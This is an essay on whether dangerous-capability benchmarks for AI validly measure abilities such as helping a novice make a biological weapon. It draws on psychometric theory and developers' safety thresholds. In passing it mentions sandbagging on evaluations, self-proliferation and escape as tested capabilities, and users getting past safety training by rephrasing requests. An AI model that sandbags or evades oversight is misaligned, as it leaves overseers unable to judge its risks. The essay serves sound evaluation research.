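# The construct validity of benchmarks that define dangerous AI capabilities

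## What is a dangerous-capability benchmark, and what is it supposed to measure?

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for judging whether an AI model has an ability that could enable severe harm. The best-known ones cover biology, cyberattacks and autonomous work. In the simplest case, a model answers dozens or hundreds of questions on a subject such as laboratory virology, and its score is a percentage. Companies and governments partly rely on these tests when making decisions about releasing a model, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that over 100 experts helped prepare.

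These tests are new. Machine-learning researchers used to focus on how accurately a system performed a set task. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that focus shifted after people began using the term "foundation model" for large, multipurpose models. Researchers began to treat a model's capabilities as something like real cognitive abilities, and around the same time critics began to doubt that scores on isolated tasks were evidence of such abilities.

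Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed extending this kind of testing to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to do it. Their nine dangerous capabilities are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to escape, earn money and run other AI systems). By the time the paper appeared, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had checked GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation ahead of their wider release.

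Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests that span a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, produce a numerical score, so that researchers could see models approaching a danger threshold. They also warned that people might trust the results too much and release risky models.

### The vocabulary

In Bengio and colleagues' glossary, a *capability* covers the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email but refuses to do so still has the capability; the refusal reflects its propensities. The conditions matter because a model may be tested in different conditions from those that cause concern. Evaluators can test how well a model answers virology questions on a server, but the worry is what a person could do with it in a makeshift laboratory, and evaluators cannot give a volunteer a pathogen and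 a chatbot to find out.

The ability to help make a weapon is a *construct*, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from performance, the way psychologists infer intelligence from answers to puzzles. Evaluators observe that performance with a *benchmark*, such as ProtocolQA, a set of 82 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with an AI system than a similar person does without it. Suppose 30 out of 100 people succeed at a laboratory task with a model's help, while 20 out of 100 similar people succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Uplift depends on both the person and the model, so the same model could give a large uplift to a beginner and none to a professor.

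*Elicitation* means the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance, and it can change a score a great deal. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to write out intermediate steps significantly raised its performance. Earlier tests without that technique underestimated what the same model could do. A poor score is therefore only a lower bound on a model's ability, and how far the model's best performance exceeds it depends on how hard the evaluators tried.

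A *capability threshold* is a level of capability, described in a developer's policy or a law, at which extra duties or safeguards begin. For example, a threshold might be that the model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. A *cut-off* is the score on a particular test that people take to show that a model may have reached the threshold, such as answering as many troubleshooting questions correctly as the average expert. Somebody has to argue that this test result is connected to what the threshold describes, which is something that might happen in the world.

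Regulators also use training compute as a cruder trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this kind of rule as a first filter because anyone can calculate the figure easily and early. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and would use more precise measures, such as capability evaluations, to choose safeguards.

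### Kinds of test, and who runs them

The easiest tests to run are multiple-choice knowledge questions. The Human Pathogens Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical knowledge about working with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority. An evaluator can run such a test on every new model and compare the results. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the multiple-choice format often lets models reach the right option by a shortcut, which inflates the score.

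Some benchmarks test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. ProtocolQA's builders altered or removed individual steps in published laboratory protocols. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, explains that a model taking the test must work back from the hypothetical outcome of the flawed procedure to the step that needs fixing. The Virology Capabilities Test, part of a suite by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers troubleshooting for virology experiments. Troubleshooting questions are more practical than a textbook quiz, but they can still be multiple choice.

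In agent tasks, evaluators give the model a goal in a simulated environment and connect it to tools through software called scaffolding, so that it can act rather than only answer questions. Cyber evaluators often use "capture-the-flag" exercises from security training, in which the contestant has to find hidden information or get past a defence. Success is usually easy to check, since the agent either has the flag or does not. But the score measures the model and its scaffolding together, so better tools could raise it without any change to the model.

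Trials with human participants measure uplift directly. Researchers give some people access to a model, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups achieve. Trials are slow and expensive, and in biology researchers have to substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one. Their results can also contradict what everybody involved believes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers thought AI was making them more productive when it was slowing them down by 19% on complex tasks. They cite another in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. Neither study concerned weapons, but if the second finding also holds for laboratory work, a high score on a question set is weak evidence of uplift.

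Developers run many of these tests on their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this internal testing, because a developer's staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers, commissioned auditors and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these external evaluators often have limited access, information and time. At the lowest of the three access levels it describes, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, and knows almost nothing about how the developer built the model. Limited access makes it harder to elicit a model's capabilities, so two honest evaluators with different access can produce different scores for the same model.

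### From a worry to a percentage

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a way to see what happens between a concept and a score. They adapt a scheme that Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, worked out for political scientists, who have long had to put numbers on things like democracy. It has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a phrase.
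2. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which ties the phrase to things somebody could observe and states which of them will count.
3. The *measurement instrument* is the working apparatus: questions, answer key, scoring rule, method of adding up.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers that come out.

Take the phrase "can help a novice make a biological weapon" and follow it down to a percentage on the Virology Capabilities Test.

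The phrase "help a novice make a biological weapon" is very loose. A novice might have no science background or a biology degree. Help might mean saving a week or making possible what was impossible before. The weapon could be a virus, bacterium, fungus or toxin, and its target could be people, animals or crops. Making one involves planning, obtaining materials, doing laboratory work and producing something usable. The amount of help also depends on what it is compared against, since the novice already has search engines, textbooks and older models.

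The next step is to choose a definition. One that would fit the test is "how accurately the model identifies what went wrong in a virology experiment". This leaves out everything outside virology, along with planning, obtaining materials and producing a weapon. It covers what the model gets right but leaves out what a novice could do with the answer, and how that compares with what the novice could do without the model. A reasonable argument for this narrowing is that laboratory work fails for practical reasons that papers tend not to mention, so troubleshooting may be where novices get stuck. That claim about novices needs its own empirical evidence.

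The next step is to turn the definition into a test. In real troubleshooting, a person might describe a problem badly, the adviser asks what the culture looked like, the person goes back and checks, and the first two suggestions fail. In the multiple-response version of the test, a question writer has already noticed and described the relevant facts, and the model selects from prewritten statements. This version leaves out both the back-and-forth and the person who must carry out the advice. The scoring rule also affects the result, because giving credit only for a completely correct selection produces lower scores than giving credit for each statement, even when the model's knowledge is the same.

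Finally, the evaluator runs the test and averages the results. The average doesn't show which questions the model missed, how many attempts it had, what prompt and tools it used, or how large the sampling error is. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* treats a measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances, so a score on a question set is an estimate about some larger population of problems. Even if the questions were a random sample, a score of 50% on a test of 82 questions, the length of ProtocolQA, would have a 95% margin of error of plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The questions are almost never a random sample, because writers choose ones that are possible to write, have a defensible answer and are safe to write down.

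Readers of a model's safety documentation see a percentage first and infer from it how dangerous the model's capabilities are. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* shows how large that inference can be. Code World Model, a model for programming work, performed roughly on par with the human expert baseline on the virology and pathogen tests. Read as a direct measure of dangerous capability, that result would mean that a coding model is about as useful to a would-be weapon maker as a trained virologist. It may be, but the score alone cannot establish this, because reducing the capability to test questions removed everything that would distinguish the model from the virologist.

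Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often jump from the background concept to the instrument without writing down the second level, an explicit definition. They give the example of benchmarks that are all meant to measure mathematical reasoning. One is based on "problem-solving abilities" and another on AI's potential contribution to mathematical research, and the two may well rank models differently. When the definition is only implicit in the questions, people who don't specialize in machine learning have trouble objecting to it. This problem is probably worse for dangerous capabilities than for mathematics, because evaluators have good reason to keep weapons-related questions private. A biosecurity expert outside the project then has neither a written definition nor the questions to criticize.

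Researchers disagree slightly about what validity covers. Adcock and Collier restrict measurement validity to the fit between the scores and the systematized concept, and treat disputes about the background concept as a separate matter. Wallach and colleagues would examine both with the same kinds of evidence. On the narrower view, a virology test could be a valid measure of virology troubleshooting and still be the wrong basis for a weapons threshold.

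### What would count as evidence

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Theorists disagree about what construct validity requires, but they repeatedly cite four kinds of evidence.

- *Content evidence* shows that the tasks cover the important parts of the construct and little else, for example because virologists agree that the questions resemble the problems that stop real experiments.
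- *Criterion evidence* shows that the score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as whether beginners who use higher-scoring models succeed more often in a real laboratory.
- *Convergent evidence* shows that the score agrees with other measures of the same construct, say a second troubleshooting test by different authors.
- *Discriminant evidence* shows that the score differs from measures of other constructs, so that a virology result is more than a restatement of how well the model reads English or takes exams.

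Reviewers have started to grade AI studies by these standards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a scoring rubric. To earn its top mark for construct validity, an evaluation must, among other things, distinguish its target from related constructs, such as strategic deception from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends that researchers define the construct in advance and check it with more than one instrument.

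### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict its real-world usefulness or risk.

Many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are supposed to measure. Besides using the multiple-choice shortcuts, a model can answer from memory if the test questions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) observes that if an agent with web access recognises the benchmark and looks up the answer key, its score partly reflects its skill at web research.

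A model's performance on a test can also differ from its performance in actual use. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

The third reason is that nobody can foresee every way people will use a system. For example, users have got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

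These errors can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Contamination and tidy test conditions inflate results, and Bengio and colleagues think benchmarks often overstate practical usefulness. Weak elicitation lowers results, as does sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than in other contexts. Overestimates matter more to someone buying software, but underestimates matter more to someone trying to rule out help with a weapon. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

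Their evidence runs only to December 2025, and most of the examples come from medicine, programming and ordinary chat. The case that the gap is just as wide for weapons-related tests rests largely on analogy. Developers have nonetheless had to act on those tests. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because their testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

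## When does a test validly measure a capability?

Psychologists were arguing about whether intelligence tests were valid a century before language models were tested on virology. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales. He thought it was quite different from measures of length and weight, which are qualities people have learned to isolate. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann imagined asking a committee of sports experts for a one-hour test that would measure every man's athletic capacity for his whole career. He wrote that this would be a large order, but no larger than what people claimed for many intelligence tests.

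### Whatever the tests test

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring offered a way to discuss intelligence test scores without first settling what intelligence is. He observed that people differ a lot on a test, that their scores barely change when they retake it, and that a different test ranks them in roughly the same order. He concluded that there was something stable to discuss, and proposed to define intelligence as "what the tests test", meaning the capacity to do well on them.

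In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman turned this kind of definition into a general doctrine, which philosophers call operationalism. He held that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations people use to measure it, so length measured with a rod and length measured with light are, strictly speaking, two concepts.

Operationalism defines a capability as whatever its test measures. This ends arguments about what a score means, but it also makes every test valid by definition. A quiz on the birthdays of famous virologists would measure virology capability perfectly if it were called the virology test. And because each new procedure creates a new concept, a developer who replaces ten bad questions has created a new capability, with no known connection to the old one, rather than improved the measurement of the original.

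Boring defined intelligence as whatever the tests test, but he called this definition narrow, wished psychologists had picked a more technical word, and meant the definition to hold only until further observation allowed them to extend it. He used correlations between tests to extend it. Subtests of arithmetic or verbal relations correlate with each other less well than whole intelligence tests do. He supposed this was because each subtest draws on a common factor plus a special ability of its own, and concluded that there is no test of pure intelligence. But if every test captures the common factor imperfectly, some tests can capture it better than others, and intelligence is no longer just whatever a given test tests.

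Most people who use a word like "hunger" mean more than a procedure for measuring it. An experimenter can define hunger as hours since feeding, but Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a theorist who means the body's need for food will reject this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. They also describe studies that defined empathy as skill in predicting how a briefly observed person would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis later showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so nobody could interpret them as a measure of skill in understanding a particular person.

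AI evaluators can make the same mistake. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the criterion an evaluator cares about, such as sound reasoning, from the metric used to quantify it. An evaluator who confuses the two can no longer ask how well the metric measures the criterion.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl had served on an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what researchers should check before they publish a test. Some tests are easy to check, such as a block-stacking test that an employer uses only to predict good work. But if a psychologist checks a test of rigidity against psychiatrists' ratings, the ratings may be no better than the test, and checking them requires another standard, which needs checking too. Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation for cases where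 nobody accepts any single outcome, or any defined pool of questions, as fully adequate to define what is being measured. The ability to help make a weapon is clearly such a case.

Their solution was the *nomological network*, a system of laws that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. The laws can be statistical, and at least some of them must involve something observable. On this view, we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict.

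In their invented example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X could therefore measure either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety disorders score highest among four diagnostic groups. If X measured ambition, it should correlate with social class and career aims, but it has almost no correlation with either. No single result is decisive, but together they suggest that X measures anxiety rather than ambition.

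Validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two have in common, 16%. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, that 16% is unrelated to creativity. Suppose the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity. This tentatively suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36% of the variance in test scores, and the correlation with arithmetic limits its share to at most 84%.

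Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which is similar to training a model on benchmark-like questions. A test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their test scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the scores.

The network approach has some problems, and its proponents acknowledged several of them. When two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault could lie in either test or in the theory of the construct. Researchers also have to accept roughly the same network to agree on whether a test is valid. If one counts only open assault as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the second may conclude from the same evidence that a test is valid while the first concludes that it isn't. The approach is also laborious. Decades later, Schimmack complained in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*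 that few researchers use such networks to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### Justified inferences and real causes

The educational psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of an interpretation or use of a score, rather than of the test itself. Michael Kane later refined this inferential account. To validate a reading test for placing children in classes, a school would set out the steps from "she got 31 out of 40" to "she belongs in this class" and find evidence for each. The same test could be valid for placing children and invalid for judging their teachers. Messick also held that the ethical consequences of using a score bear on validity.

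Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden replied in 2004 that this had made a simple idea complicated. On their causal account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation alone is not enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age, but shoe size is not a valid measure of vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary doesn't cause larger feet. A defender of networks could answer that a good network would rule out shoe size, since it would predict that the correlation vanishes among children of the same age. The causal theorist objects that the network theorist has then used causal knowledge to decide which correlations to look for.

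Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for applying Cronbach and Meehl's account to language models. His main objection to the causal account is that it requires capabilities to exist inside the model as real attributes, and researchers have little evidence that they do. Interpretability research, which looks for the internal mechanisms behind a model's outputs, has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, and has not found a robust one for reasoning. A causal theorist could accept this and conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities at all, but Freiesleben thinks this would discard a useful way of describing and predicting what models do.

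Freiesleben objects that the inferential account gives researchers little help in working out what a construct like reasoning is, because it starts from the conclusions people want to draw. He also argues that by including ethics and consequences, the account makes validity depend on so many considerations that it becomes hard to tell when anyone has established it. He notes that even Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them.

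He proposes that researchers write the network before the benchmark. For reasoning, he would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general ability at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and check whether that score rises and falls with related capabilities such as working memory. If the pattern doesn't match the theory, he would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He also thinks networks are more practical for models than for people, because it's easier to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model than to get the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests.

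Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben grants that coherence doesn't prove causation, but replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least necessary. That seems right, but wrong theories could predict the same correlations, and there may be many such theories for models, which often share training data and methods.

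His own conclusion supplies the best reply to him, at least for dangerous capabilities. He recommends networks for a field in which people still disagree about what the constructs mean, but he writes that the network account would benefit from the inferential tradition if attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. For weapons and cyberattack tests, that shift has already happened. Developers add safeguards because of these scores while the constructs are still vague, so the field needs both network and inferential work at once. Psychologists spent decades on the network for human reasoning, but there is no comparable theory to borrow for "ability to help a novice make a weapon".

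### What it means for a model to be able to do something

All of these theories came from testing people, and there is usually rough agreement on what it means for a person to have an ability. It's less clear what it means for a model to have one. One right answer isn't enough, since a program that prints random characters will eventually print the correct diagnosis of a failed experiment. Even many right answers aren't enough if the model has memorised the answer key. Wrong answers don't show that the model lacks the ability either, because a different prompt may bring it out.

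The *conditional analysis* of ability handles these cases fairly well. Since the early twentieth century, some philosophers have held that a person is able to do something if her attempt to do it would succeed. It's doubtful that models try to do things in the sense that people do, so the version for models uses a less demanding notion of trying. A model counts as "trying" to diagnose an experiment when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that, rather than at, say, repeating a memorised sentence. The model has the capability if, under some conditions of use (prompt, tools and settings), it reliably succeeds across a range of problems when it tries in this sense.

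Evaluators can check whether a model is trying to solve a question, rather than recalling an answer, by changing the question. Suppose a question describes a harmless cell culture that died because the incubator was too hot, and the model correctly blames the incubator. Its answer should change if an evaluator rewrites the question with a normal temperature and a contaminated flask, but not if the evaluator only rephrases the sentences. A model that still blames the incubator when the temperature is normal was probably recalling an answer. This test is limited because it isn't always clear which changes should affect the answer, and because two different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

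The conditional analysis also explains why a model that refuses a task can still have the capability, because safety training mostly makes it less likely to try. Similarly, if a company added a filter that blocked every harmful output, the model would still have the capability even though the product would not, which matters if someone steals the model. Carro and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report exactly which system they tested, including its version and parameters, and to report the test conditions separately.

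The analysis runs into a problem when a model's safety training works perfectly. If no prompt could get the model to attempt a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. Similarly, someone with a severe phobia might pick up a spider easily if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try. One fix is to also require that the model have a realistic chance of making the attempt.

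Testing for a capability requires deciding how reliably a model must succeed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes a model's accuracy, which is its chance of being right in one attempt, from its capability, which depends on whether it can produce a right answer at all. The paper counts a model as able to produce a right answer if the probability of its doing so is above a minimum, typically between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries.

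*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires success to be likely enough to rule out lucky guesses. It also illustrates how hard it is to show that a model can't do something. If a model fails all 128 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 90%.

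A model that has lost some abilities entirely can have the same average score as one that has kept nearly all of them but become unreliable. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that attempts ten tasks several times each. In one version, it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, for a pass rate of 60%. In another, it solves nine tasks at least once in four attempts but no task all four times, which could also give a pass rate of 60%, depending on how many attempts succeed.

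How reliable a model must be to be dangerous depends on the task. An attacker whose software can check whether an exploit worked can keep retrying, so occasional success is enough. Unreliable advice is much less useful to a beginner in a laboratory, who may be unable to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one and could lose weeks to a wrong answer.

### A score as an inference

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that people can only infer a capability from benchmark results by using a theory of how the capability produces answers, and that most evaluators never state their theory.

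Benchmarks usually rely, without stating it, on classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error. Capability is then average accuracy, with every question counting equally. Item response theory instead treats ability as a hidden quantity. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, so success on hard questions is stronger evidence of ability. A third option is to list separate skills and specify which ones each question requires. This approach allows for a model answering incorrectly despite having the required skills, or guessing correctly without them.

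These theories all treat errors as random noise, which is a roughly plausible assumption for people but a poor one for AI. A language model's answers can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the earlier conversation. Benchmarks typically present each question in a single wording, so their scores reflect both the capability and the effect of that wording.

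To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question, and analysed the same answers under four theories. One model was equally accurate on a vocabulary task and a sarcasm task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because those questions were easier. Estimates of social reasoning changed even more. Under a theory that included social reasoning but not world knowledge, poor answers about film recommendations counted as weak social reasoning. Adding world knowledge as a separate skill partly explained those answers and markedly raised the social reasoning scores.

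The demonstration is small and its tasks are fairly simple, and the models ranked in mostly the same order under plain accuracy and item response theory. The problem may therefore matter little to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. It matters more for a dangerous-capability threshold, which concerns how much of a particular ability one model has. If a model fails virology questions because it misreads long descriptions, an evaluator whose theory includes only virology skill will underestimate how much virology the model knows.

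Jo and Wilson consider the objection that a test needs no stated theory if its scores predict real outcomes. They agree that prediction is the final test, but think a stated theory helps people see what a score predicts and why it might stop predicting it. For weapons, evaluators can check predictions only against harmless substitutes, so they need some theory to argue that the substitutes resemble the real thing.

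### The same virology test under each account

A developer might want to call the Virology Capabilities Test, with its questions about what went wrong in an experiment, a valid measure.

An operationalist would call a test valid if there were a complete record of its procedure, including the questions, answer key, prompt and scoring rule. A developer could then report a valid score for performance on the Virology Capabilities Test. Changing the scoring rule to give credit for partly correct selections would create a second capability, and neither capability would have an established connection to weapons.

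Under the network account, the developer would first have to write down what virology troubleshooting ability should and shouldn't correlate with. For example, practising virologists should score higher on the test than other biologists. The developer would then check those predictions against convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence, such as agreement with a second troubleshooting test. Whether existing scores pass the discriminant check is a statistical question.

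For Messick and Kane, validity depends on how the developer plans to use the score, so evidence that supports one use may be useless for another. A developer that plans to release a model without extra safeguards when its score is low must show that a low score means the model wouldn't help a weapon maker, even with better prompting. A developer that plans to add safeguards when the score is high must show that success on test questions carries over to new problems, that success on new problems carries over to a conversation with a confused beginner, and that the beginner can act on good advice.

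A causal theorist would ask whether the model has such a thing as troubleshooting skill, and whether more of it produces higher scores. This is easier to test in models than in people, because researchers can experiment on models freely. They could train two copies of a model, one without virology texts, and see whether that copy scores lower on virology but the same on other tests. They can also intervene on the steps of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) defines a model's capability on a task by its success rates when it works unaided, when it is given correct answers to the prerequisite steps, and when it is given wrong ones. If a model chooses the right fix only when told what the failed culture shows, its weakness is in reading the evidence. Such experiments separate some causes of a low score, though they don't locate a skill inside the model.

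The accounts come apart when the evidence is mixed. The table gives three imagined findings and the verdict that each account would probably support.

| Finding | Operational | Network | Inferential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the answer key | Valid, since the procedure is unchanged | Invalid once a second troubleshooting test disagrees | Invalid for claims about new problems | Invalid, since memory produced the score |
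| High scorers help beginners more, but only because they are better at everything | Valid | Doubtful as a measure of virology in particular | Possibly valid for choosing which models to examine further | Valid for general ability, invalid for virology troubleshooting |
| The score tracks troubleshooting skill exactly, but beginners still fail because they lack manual skill | Valid | Valid for troubleshooting, with no support for the link to weapons | Invalid as grounds for a weapons threshold | Valid for troubleshooting |

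The last row probably describes the most common kind of disagreement about these tests. A virologist can call the test excellent and a policy analyst can call it invalid, even if they agree on every fact. It helps to ask each of them what the test is supposed to be valid for.

### When the construct is "dangerous"

Troubleshooting skill could plausibly be a property of a model, but how dangerous the model is also depends on the world around it. A model that can exploit a particular software flaw becomes less dangerous when the vendor fixes the flaw and its customers install the update, even though the model's score on an old test containing that flaw stays the same. A new vaccine could make a model's virology knowledge less dangerous, and cheaper laboratory equipment could make it more so.

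The people using the model matter just as much. "This model can do it" can be true when "a beginner can do it with this model" is false, and vice versa. A model can't physically grow a virus, but its advice might let a beginner do it. Another model might have all the necessary information but present it too poorly for a beginner to follow. Carro and colleagues define capability evaluations to exclude studies that measure an AI system's effect on human users. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means that an uplift trial doesn't count as a capability evaluation, even though many capability thresholds describe uplift.

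"Dangerous" also expresses a judgement about what matters. Knowing how to rescue a failed virus culture is useful to vaccine researchers too, so somebody has to decide how much possible harm outweighs that benefit. Any cut-off is a choice of this sort, including Shevlane and colleagues' line for extreme harm. A low cut-off puts safeguards on some harmless models, and a high one lets some harmful models through. Data about the model can't determine how to weigh those errors against each other.

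Whether an ability is dangerous depends partly on users, defences and what people count as serious harm, and this creates a different problem for each account of validity. A causal theorist would have to say that no benchmark measures danger, since there is no dangerousness in the model to cause the answers. At best the benchmark measures an ability that is dangerous in current circumstances. A network theorist could add users and defences to the network, but would have to revise it whenever they changed, and people with different ideas of serious harm would not accept the same network. The inferential account has a place for values, because Messick counted the consequences of using a score as part of validity. But a test could then become invalid because society grew less tolerant of risk, without any new fact about the test or the model.

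It seems clearer to validate the test of an ability separately from arguing that the ability is dangerous, and to make the value judgements in that argument explicit. A developer would then need evidence that the test measures virology troubleshooting, and an argument that this level of skill is unacceptable given the model's users and the defences in place. That argument goes out of date faster than the evidence, so a two-year-old score may still accurately describe a model that is no longer safe to release.

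## How does a test score come to stand for the capability?

Anthropic has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons called CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of the company's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, create or obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The definition describes what people could do with a model's help and sets no numerical cutoff. To apply it, Anthropic's staff have to choose tests, decide which results would be worrying, and judge whether the model meets the definition. People outside the company mostly hear only the final judgment, and they can easily mistake it for a discovery about the model because they don't see the choices behind it.

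### The threshold in words

Companies sometimes change the wording of a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic threshold that was very similar to CB-1. It also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and it had no condition about catastrophic damage.

CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, changed more. It used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy instead requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace a world-leading specialist could meet the old threshold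 but not the new one with the same test scores.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It also said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help would seem to meet the threshold under its old wording.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open new ones. For biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The year sets a baseline, which Anthropic's sentence leaves open, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help.

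*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's earlier policy a score of 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. One threshold for automated AI research was fairly precise, but Anthropic didn't explain in the policy how it would measure it. The reviewers wanted thresholds to correspond to the tests the company runs. That would make verdicts easier to check, but it would also bring the definition of the danger closer to what the company can test.

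### From a sentence to a set of tests

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes several kinds of tests for a single threshold. They include trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring a bioweapon, probing by experts, long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and a task about getting DNA orders past synthesis companies' screening. Each covers part of what a weapon maker would need, but none shows a novice producing a weapon.

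So the company has to argue from the pieces to the whole. *The Evaluation Differential* uses the term "inference validity" for the question of which claims a measurement can support. It observes that system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, put test results next to safety conclusions but rarely explain the reasoning that connects them.

A cut-off can hide the step from test score to capability. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI researchers had experts grade participants' written answers to biology tasks out of ten, and treated a score of at least eight as a sign of increased concern. The researchers acknowledged that this number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who did the grading. A reader who later learns only that a model "crossed the threshold" cannot tell that a different panel of graders might have kept it below.

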